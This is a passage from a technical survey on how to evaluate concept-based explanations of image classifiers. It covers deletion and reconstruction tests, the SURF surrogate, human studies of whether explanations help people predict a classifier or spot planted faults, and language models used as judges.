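Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 3 and 1 to a logit of 8. Removing them in that order leaves logits of 4, 1 and 0, an average of 1.7. Removing them in the reverse order leaves 7, 4 and 0, an average of 3.7. The lower average identifies the better ranking. But the test uses only the order, so an explanation that gave the importances as 100, 2 and 1 would score the same as the correct one.

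The test also depends on how the analyst removes a concept. ACE greys out its pixels, MCD paints over them with a generative model, HU-MCD masks them inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove one concept completely without affecting the others. Altered activations, like altered images, may also be unlike anything in the training data.

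Which pixel appears most important can depend on the colour used to replace it. Suppose a logit equals the first pixel's value plus three times the second's, and the values are 6 and 3. Replacing a pixel with black, or 0, lowers the logit by 6 for the first pixel and 9 for the second. Replacing it with a dark grey of 2 lowers the logit by 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in real classifiers. They used deletion to rank more than 15 heatmap methods for explaining a ResNet-50's decisions, and the ranking changed considerably with the fill. They also proved that different methods are optimal for different fills even when the model is linear. Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the best when the fill is zeros, while two methods based on plain gradients are the best when it is added random noise.

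Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, so the stability may reflect how the network handles such pictures. To address this, Picard and colleagues search for an image that makes each classifier's last-layer activations zero and use it as the fill. By their measures, this fill removed information more effectively than the usual ones and stayed closer to familiar images.

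*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several other fixes. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so that their unfamiliarity no longer affects the score, but the retrained model is not the one the analyst wanted to explain. ROAD instead estimates the missing content from its surroundings. Two newer methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to make the test less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

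Even with a well-chosen fill, these tests miss most combinations of features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion measure the classifier's response only along the chosen sequence of changes. Developers can also optimise a method for the score itself, and a good score is then weak evidence of anything else. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises heatmaps directly for insertion and deletion, then evaluates them with two kinds of alteration because the scores are sensitive to the kind used.

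Deletion is still useful for comparing importance scores for the same set of concepts, especially with a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number chosen at random from those that supported the prediction. This separates the effect of the ranking from the damage that any removal would do.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts from their specially built model in order of exact contribution, its accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by approximate importance scores. At one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few removals, which they traced to a small set of concepts that contributed to decisions for every class. A steep drop can therefore mean that the removal disabled the network in general, not that the concepts distinguish one class from another. As a control,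 they repeated the test without removing the shared concepts, and the ranking by exact contribution still did better.

### Reconstructing the activations

ICE's reconstruction test removes nothing. It compares the head's predictions from the original and the reconstructed activations.

This is better than checking only how closely the reconstruction matches the activations. Bhusal and colleagues measured both on a ResNet-34, using 25 concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes. They compared the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

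KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_C ln(p_C/q_C)

where p and q are the probabilities from the original and reconstructed activations. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 0.24 in the wolf example.

| Method | Error in the activations | KL divergence of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The order is exactly reversed, so the method that best reproduced the activations was the worst at reproducing the predictions. FACE has an advantage in reproducing the predictions because it minimises the KL divergence as it extracts concepts, but ICE and CRAFT don't do this and their order is also reversed.

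Comparing only the top class could also hide errors. For pictures of English springers, a breed of dog, all three methods preserved the classifier's answer, but CRAFT and ICE changed the other probabilities considerably. For pictures of trains, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved only 40% of the correct answers.

Kumar and Ahuja object that a KL divergence is useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on its own. A bound partly answers this objection, since the share of misplaced probability cannot exceed √(KL/2). In the wolf example, the limit is 0.34 and the true share is 0.3. FACE's average KL divergence of 0.220 would allow an average share of up to about 0.33, which is not very reassuring.

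A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known concepts. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts while reproducing about 71% of the variation. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues recommend including such random versions in future evaluations.

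The test also fails to check the importances shown to the reader. In the earlier example with three activations, non-negative matrix factorisation gave two concepts scores of 3 and 1.5. The concepts' true weights were 2 and 0, so they explained 6 of a logit of 7. If a faulty explanation listed the importances as 0 and 2, the reconstruction test would still give 6, because it uses only the scores and the concept vectors. A reader who multiplied the scores by the listed importances would get 3.

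### How a learned surrogate can hide a poor explanation

ConceptSHAP (2020) trains a small neural network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, then runs the classifier's original head on the rebuilt activations. The training can make up for bad concepts.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and an explanation arbitrarily labels a₁ + a₂ "stripes" and a₁ − a₂ "mane". Half the sum of these two scores is a₁, and half their difference is a₂. A surrogate that learns this can recover both activations and reproduce all the classifier's outputs. Its success shows that the scores contain the necessary information, but not that either score represents stripes or manes.

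The same thing happens at full scale. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that add a layer of named concepts to a finished network and then train a new head on the concept scores. When they replaced the concepts with random combinations of activations, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, was close to that of models with the same number of meaningful concepts. They also proved that if the activations vary in only m independent directions, a head can recover the activations exactly from m or more random combinations.

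To expose the problem, they compared the learned head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. This was possible because they used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, where the rule is known. The concepts came from several sources:

| Source of the concepts | Concept labels correct | Accuracy with learned head | Accuracy with fixed head |
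|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures from the same task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled pictures that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. All four sets of concepts look almost perfect with the learned head, but the fixed head shows that the last set is nearly useless. The 85% in that row is misleading because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model can be right about most of them by rarely detecting anything.

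### The SURF surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate that is simple, uses every part of the explanation and predicts every class. They argue that it should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader would need to get from the concepts to the answer. If that step needs a neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the classifier decides. Their test, called Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, predicts the logit for class c as

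ŷ_c = α₁u₁ + … + α_k u_k + b_c

where u₁ to u_k are the picture's scores on the concepts for that class, α₁ to α_k are their stated importances, and b_c is the classifier's own constant. SURF has nothing to train. In the example with the faulty importances, it predicts 3 when the true logit is 7, so it detects the fault that the reconstruction test missed.

If each stated importance equals the concept's true weight, SURF's sum is identical to the output of the reconstruction test. Any difference between the two tests at the last layer therefore comes from the stated importances.

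SURF has two error measures, each averaged over the test pictures:

logit error = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |y_C − ŷ_C|) / C

probability error = (|p₁ − p̂₁| + … + |p_C − p̂_C|) / 2

Here C is the number of classes, y and p are the classifier's logits and probabilities, and hats mark the surrogate's. The probability error is the share of misplaced probability, which was 0.3 in the wolf example. It runs from 0 to 1, but likely classes dominate it, so it can be low even if the surrogate is badly wrong about the unlikely ones. The logit error counts every class equally. However, its scale varies between classifiers, and adding 3 to every predicted logit would increase it without changing any probabilities.

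#### Checking the tests with random explanations

A faithfulness test should give worse results as an explanation becomes more random. Kumar and Ahuja checked this on a ResNet-50 trained to classify the photographs in Caltech-101 into 101 categories. They started with a "perfect" explanation that has one concept per class. Each concept vector is the direction of that class's weight vector, and the concept's importance is the weight vector's length. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept vectors too.

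| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Learned surrogate, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

As expected, the reconstruction test doesn't detect the random importances, while SURF's probability error rises from 0 to 0.862. Agreement on the top class falls only to 97.5%, so even with SURF's surrogate, a badly wrong explanation would have looked nearly perfect by this measure.

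The learned surrogate agreed with the classifier 97.6% of the time when given a random explanation, but only 9% of the time when given a perfect one. With the random explanation, its average logit error was 168, compared with about 2 for the perfect explanation, so it had learned to pick the same class as the classifier without reproducing the classifier's scores. The 9% is probably a failure of training, because the surrogate has about a million adjustable parameters and could in principle have reproduced the logits exactly from the perfect explanation. Better training might fix that result, but it wouldn't fix the more serious problem of the high score for random concepts.

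SURF's perfect score was guaranteed, because inserting the class weights into its formula gives the classifier's last layer. The check is informative only about how the error changes when the explanation gets worse.

### Results for seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven ways of extracting concepts from the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the completely random explanation from the check above, which had only one concept per class.

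| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth of the probability. The first four methods would look almost the same if judged only by the top class, although ICE's probability error is more than three times the autoencoder's.

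CRAFT's probability error is about the same as the random explanation's, but CRAFT matches the classifier's top class 90.6% of the time, while the random explanation almost never does. The reason is probably scale, since CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, not amounts of logit. Multiplying concept scores by small fractions can rank the classifier's top class first while giving all the classes nearly equal probabilities. ICE has a similar problem because Kumar and Ahuja ran it with TCAV scores, which are shares of pictures.

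Both methods also use concept scores and importances that are never negative, so their concepts can't count as evidence against a class. SURF is right to record this as a failure if readers take the importances as amounts, but it would be fairer to also report the result after multiplying all the predicted logits by one fitted number. Scale is unlikely to be the whole problem, because these methods also ranked the classes poorly. The rank correlation between the predicted logits and the classifier's, which runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their scale, was 0.07 for CRAFT, 0.09 for ICE and only 0.37 for the autoencoder.

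"Five concepts per class" also means different things for different methods. The autoencoder has 505 concepts shared by all the classes, of which five are active at a time. MCD and HU-MCD use five subspaces, so they have more numbers for fitting the classifier than CRAFT does. However, Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero for both MCD and HU-MCD, so it couldn't account for anything the concepts missed.

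#### Other networks and tasks

The autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two older networks, though its probability error varied widely, from 0.226 on InceptionV3 to 0.567 on VGG11. On VGG11, its logit error was only 0.47, less than half its logit error on the ResNet-50, so a small logit error doesn't guarantee a small probability error. ICE matched the classifier's top class on VGG11 more often than the autoencoder did (93.7% against 62.4%), despite larger errors on both of SURF's measures.

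For a network that predicts attributes of faces in CelebA, such as whether someone is wearing a hat, MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of attributes, compared with 81.9% for the autoencoder, 76.1% for ICE and about 51% for ConceptSHAP and CDISCO. CRAFT's surrogate agreed on only 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may have predicted that nearly every attribute was present, since CRAFT's concepts can't be evidence against an attribute. If so, a surrogate that always predicted "absent" would agree about 80% of the time, which is better than ICE and only slightly worse than the autoencoder.

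In the third task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages. Only the autoencoder and CDISCO could be used. The autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average, so the autoencoder's error is large enough to matter to someone trying to find out why the network misjudges certain faces.

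#### Adding more concepts

Adding concepts to an explanation did not always make it more faithful when Kumar and Ahuja tested this on the Caltech-101 network. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, extra concepts helped only slightly or made at least one of the errors worse. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains eventually became small. Stopping where the improvement levels off is reasonable, and better than the usual habit of picking 10 or 25 concepts.

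HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues had used a deletion test and found HU-MCD more faithful, so the ranking depends on both the test and the number of concepts.

Bhusal and colleagues found more benefit from longer explanations when they evaluated FACE with deletion and insertion tests. On ImageNet, FACE's scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. FACE is designed to preserve the classifier's predictions, which may be why extra concepts helped it more than they helped CRAFT or ICE under SURF. But the two papers also used different tests, so comparing their results doesn't show whether this is the reason.

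### The limits of SURF

SURF works only at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built a model that gives exact contributions at any layer and loses less than three percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

Methods designed for one class at a time are at a disadvantage. CRAFT finds its concepts for "accordion" using only pictures that the classifier labels as accordions. To predict all the logits for a picture of a panda, SURF has to score the panda on the accordion concepts, which were never meant to describe it. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of the main reasons for the large errors. The test is appropriate for someone who wants to know how the classifier tells accordions from everything else, but stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know which features of accordions it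 responds to. Reporting the logit error for the pictured class separately would help both.

The perfect explanation is useless to people because it amounts to saying that the classifier predicts "accordion" when the activations point in the accordion direction. A low SURF error is therefore no evidence that an explanation is worth reading, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting it together with a test of interpretability. The surrogate is also not quite the mental arithmetic they describe, because no reader would do the 505 multiplications needed to predict the classifier's answer for one picture, with five concepts for each of 101 classes.

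SURF also can't detect a wrong concept name. It uses the concept vectors and their importances, so the errors would be the same if someone swapped the labels "stripes" and "grass". Planting a known rule in a classifier can test the names along with the rest of the explanation, but only for that classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concepts against true labels, which are rarely available for real images.

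They also found a warning sign that can be checked without concept labels for the classifier's own pictures. They trained a simple model to distinguish activations for the probe dataset from activations for the pictures the classifier normally receives. The easier the two sets were to distinguish, the more mistakes the concept vectors made on the classifier's pictures (correlation above 0.9). This result comes from artificial shapes, but the check is easy enough to run before trusting any concept vector learned from someone else's images.

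## Testing whether people understand the explanation

SURF's "perfect" explanation reproduces a classifier exactly, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Faithfulness therefore doesn't show whether an explanation helps people. Studies with participants have tested this by measuring four different things.

| What the test measures | Typical task | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
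| Coherence | Find the odd one out among several image crops | Whether the classifier uses the concept |
| Shared naming | Describe the crops in a word | Whether the shared name is correct |
| Prediction | Guess the classifier's answers for new pictures | Whether people would notice an unexpected fault |
| Fault-finding | Judge a classifier that relies on a planted cue | Whether people would find other faults |

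Someone can easily do well on one test and badly on another. They might recognize the concept in five crops as "fur" and still be unable to predict whether the classifier will label the next picture a wolf or a husky. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which studies text classifiers, therefore used an odd-one-out test and ratings with 42 people, and a prediction test with 24.

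Asking people whether they understand an explanation measures none of the four. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), a set of 19 studies with 950 participants, asked people to rate their own understanding on a five-point scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average rating was 3.7 after they read how a method worked, 3.8 after they had used it, and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

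### Coherent concepts and shared names

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants sets of six images, five of which showed the same concept. Participants found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. In a second experiment, 30 participants compared four segments of one ACE concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

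Participants agreed much less on what to call the concepts. On average, 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This difference could matter to an analyst, because a classifier that responds to faces would behave differently from one that responds to people when someone has their back to the camera.

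ACE's coherence score is nearly perfect partly because the method discards outlying segments. Discarding more of them would probably raise the score without making the explanation more faithful to the classifier.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of CRAFT using five crops, one of which came from a different concept in the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. CRAFT can split a concept into narrower ones by factorising the activations of an earlier layer. This raised the scores to 75% and 67%, although only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant. The questions differed from ACE's, so these lower scores don't show that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent.

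### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly. They had 1,150 online workers study five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predict its answers for seven new ones. Participants did this three times. Some saw heatmaps while they were learning, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap could give away the answer.

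The study had two comparison groups. One saw no explanation, and the other saw heatmaps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention.

In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the picture. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The classifier misclassified half of the husky and wolf pictures and half of the fox pictures, so someone who just recognised the animal would score only 50% on those tasks.

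Fel and colleagues later used the same test for ACE and CRAFT. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from their published results.

| Shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Irrelevant heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
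| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Colin and colleagues summarise such results as a usefulness score:

utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

The full version of CRAFT has a score of 94.5 / 61.6, or 1.53, on huskies and wolves. A score of 1 means the explanation made no difference.

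ACE's results show that coherent concepts don't necessarily help people predict what a classifier will do. Its concepts scored 99% in the odd-one-out test, but seeing them improved people's predictions by only 9 points for huskies and 3 for leaves, and made them 13 points worse for foxes. The two experiments used different classes, so the comparison is loose, but an analyst who had seen only the coherence score would have expected much better predictions.

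The concepts-only version of CRAFT is the closest to a purely global explanation. It was about as useful as the best heatmaps, which scored 82.5% for huskies and 85.0% for leaves. Most of CRAFT's advantage on huskies came from also showing where each concept appeared in individual pictures. Fel and colleagues reused the earlier study's results for the groups without concepts, so they compared people recruited at different times.

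None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps fail there because they show which regions of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects in them, and the important regions of the two foxes look very similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because concepts are meant to show what the classifier detects, and they didn't help either.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps that did best on deletion tests were the most useful to people. They found no positive relationship, and perhaps a weak negative one. A good deletion score therefore can't replace testing whether an explanation helps people. The result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion tests are a flawed measure of it.

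### Believing wrong answers

In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues asked people to use explanations to judge a classifier's individual answers. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of a picture; ProtoPNet, which compares parts of the picture with stored examples; and ProtoTree, which arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Each study had 50 participants.

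In one task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and decided whether the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the right answer. The classes were bird species, and their names were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

| Method | Wrong answers that people believed | Right answer chosen from four, when the classifier was right |
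|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the classifier's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so people might have believed the classifier anyway. The second task is stronger evidence because ProtoTree's users scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

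When the classifier was wrong, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose the right bird 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which bird the classifier had chosen, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the classifier's choice, but not judge whether to trust it. Researchers would miss this difference if they asked participants only for the correct bird.

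Part-based explanations can mislead even an attentive reader. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined transformer classifiers that credit their decisions to parts of an object. Existing models still gave a part 75–95% of its original credit after it was replaced with a plain colour, because self-attention had mixed in evidence from the rest of the picture. Someone told that a bird's beak was important would expect hiding the beak to change the score, but for these models the correlation between a part's stated importance and the effect of removing it was at most 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.94 with the paper's own model, which processes each part separately.

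### Finding a fault that nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help people find an unexpected fault. They trained classifiers to associate one class with a planted cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes made it choose the associated class more than 85% of the time.

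The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
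|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the sound one, so they had some doubts, but not enough to reject it. A low rating also doesn't prove that someone had found the cue.

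TCAV did best when people were warned about the cue, which makes sense because it needs a concept to test. ACE doesn't need a concept chosen in advance, but it can help people notice an unknown cue only if its segmentation step separates that cue from the rest of the image. When Adebayo and colleagues applied this step to pictures with a planted tag, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

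*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its method automatically compares the explanations of faulty and sound models. This can show that the explanations differ, but a person inspecting one classifier has no sound model to compare it with and might not notice anything wrong. Counterfactual images gave better results with people in the driving study described earlier.

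### Newer studies of sparse autoencoders

Recent studies of sparse autoencoders have mostly tested whether people can interpret individual concepts. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 participants looked at images for each concept and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if it was interpretable. These answers are opinions about whether a concept seems coherent, so two people could both answer "yes" while seeing different things in the same images.

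In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants described two concepts in words and then predicted how active each would be in different parts of new pictures. Most correctly identified the concepts as "branches" and "water", but found the predictions much harder. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect.

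The gap between naming and predicting seen in older work therefore also appears with sparse autoencoders, although the evidence covers only two concepts. Predicting one concept's activation is probably easier than predicting a classifier's answer, which depends on many concepts and their weights, but neither study tested this.

Some of the pictures didn't activate the concept at all. The 7 of 16 participants who recognised all or almost all of these had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests that one-word names, which are convenient for measuring agreement, may leave out what people need to make predictions.

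### Language models as judges

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of concepts, far too many to test on people. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore adapted an automated test from research on language models:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and have a vision-language model write a caption for each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations from five pictures that strongly activate a concept, and ask it to describe the concept.
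3. Give it the description and the captions from ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the concept and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

As a check, the researchers shuffled the captions. The average correlation fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the scores depended on what was in the pictures.

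The evidence that these scores match human judgement is weak. For 14 pictures from the two tested concepts, the correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be very strong or almost absent. The language model also predicted better than people did, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, so a description that works for a language model may not be enough for a person.

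A low score is ambiguous too, because the captions may have left out the relevant detail. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the activations. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that standard measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with one another or with the automated score.

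*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used existing human labels instead of a language model. It looked for small groups of autoencoder concepts that are together active in the same pictures that have a given label. Suppose ten pictures are labeled as showing a bird with a striped belly, and one concept is active only in six of them and another only in the other four. Together the two concepts match the label perfectly, though neither matches it well alone.

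Klotz and colleagues then made pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one property, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they compared, only this one and the match between concepts and labels reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their concepts tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their tests need no new participants, but they don't count understandable concepts that nobody has labelled.

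Language models can also replace people in a prediction test, as *ConSim* (2025) proposed for text classifiers. The language model reads an explanation and some example answers, then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model may barely use the explanation.

The texts were chosen so that the classifier was right about half of them, which means that always giving the correct answer would predict the classifier's output 50% of the time. On several datasets, a language model scored above 70% with only the task description and class names. It must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly. For a classifier of professions, one explanation associated dentists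 with teeth and dentistry, while another listed "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against the dentist class. Both led to the same average score of 71.2%.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" was meant to make the language model use the explanation, but it created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote a deliberately empty explanation whose only concepts were the class names. It beat all the real methods because it revealed which label meant "surgeon" without describing how the classifier recognises one. These experiments used text and fairly small language models. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would probably also be better at solving the task without them.

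Language models are useful for screening large numbers of concepts and discarding descriptions that don't predict activations. Researchers still need to test people to find out how much a person will remember, whether a clear explanation will make someone trust a wrong answer, and whether an analyst will recognise a cue as a fault.

### A minimal design

Someone with a finished global explanation could test it on people as follows:

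1. **Choose two classes that the classifier sometimes confuses.** Use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that recognising the object isn't enough to predict the classifier.
2. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One sees the explanation, one sees an equally long explanation of an unrelated classifier, and one sees none. Each person should belong to only one group, because people improve with practice.
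3. **Teach all the groups with the same pictures and answers.** Fifteen pictures in three rounds worked for Colin and colleagues. Keep the explanation short, since the longer concept lists in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study took people more time without improving predictions.
4. **Test with new pictures.** Explanations of individual test pictures should be hidden. A global explanation can stay visible, because it is the same for every picture and can't give away a particular answer.
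5. **Ask two separate questions about each picture:** what the classifier will answer, and what the correct answer is. The main result is the difference between groups on the first question.
6. **Repeat the test with a copy of the classifier that has a planted fault.** Ask people to describe anything wrong with it before mentioning any possible cue, and count only descriptions that identify the cue.

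The number of people a study needs depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 30 people per group, as in Colin and colleagues' study, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 140 people per group, so ACE's 3-point improvement on leaves could easily be chance.

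Testing explanations on people is fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task, and one HIVE study with 50 people cost $70. Kim and colleagues found that the main obstacle is the time and skill needed to design the study and its interface, and they published theirs for others to reuse.

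## Choosing how much faithfulness to give up for clarity

Longer explanations often match a classifier better, but shorter ones are easier for people to use. An analyst who has measured both faithfulness and clarity therefore has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Some researchers argue that no method can avoid this choice. Others attribute the trade-off to poor methods, or to the decision to explain an opaque model instead of building a readable one.

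### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Grad-CAM* that a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable, and vice versa. A fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, and nobody can read that for a deep network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same premise. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so any explanation that people need alongside the model "must be wrong" somewhere.

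The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this the soundness-explainability trade-off. It assumes that people naturally understand weighted sums of a few features. The network is a perfectly sound explanation of itself, but people can't read it. A single short sum covering the whole network and every input would be readable but can't be sound. Existing methods approximate less than that. LIME fits a sum to the whole network, but only near one image. Grad-CAM approximates only the last few layers, but for any image.

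### What the argument leaves open

Let F(L) be the highest faithfulness that any explanation of length L or less can reach. F never falls as L grows, because raising the maximum length still allows all the shorter explanations. Most explanations are less faithful than F(L) for their length, so a better method could make them more faithful without making them longer.

Selvaraju and colleagues improved both clarity and faithfulness by combining guided backpropagation, an older kind of heatmap, with Grad-CAM. Online workers asked which of two objects a heatmap showed were right 61% of the time with the combined version and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. To measure faithfulness, the researchers compared each heatmap with the effect of covering each part of the picture. The correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.26, which still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

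The full model is the shortest exact account of itself when an explanation has to match its intermediate steps (explanatory faithfulness), but not always when the explanation only has to match its behaviour (behavioural faithfulness). Suppose a network has two linear layers in a row, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Together they have two million weights, but multiplying the two weight matrices gives a single layer with one million weights and exactly the same outputs. Real networks usually have a nonlinear step between the layers, which prevents this, so the example shows only that exceptions are possible.

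Equally faithful explanations can also differ in clarity. Rocchi and colleagues start from the case where different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. An analyst can then choose the clearest one without giving up faithfulness.

### An experiment that measured both sides

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness and interpretability for the same three extraction methods when they introduced ICE. For faithfulness, they extracted between 5 and 50 concepts per class from two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one for 200 bird species. They then compared the predictions from the reconstructed activations with the original predictions, measuring whether the predicted class stayed the same and how much the correct class's logit changed. PCA was the most faithful, followed closely by NMF, and k-means was the least. PCA's lead over NMF grew as they added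 concepts.

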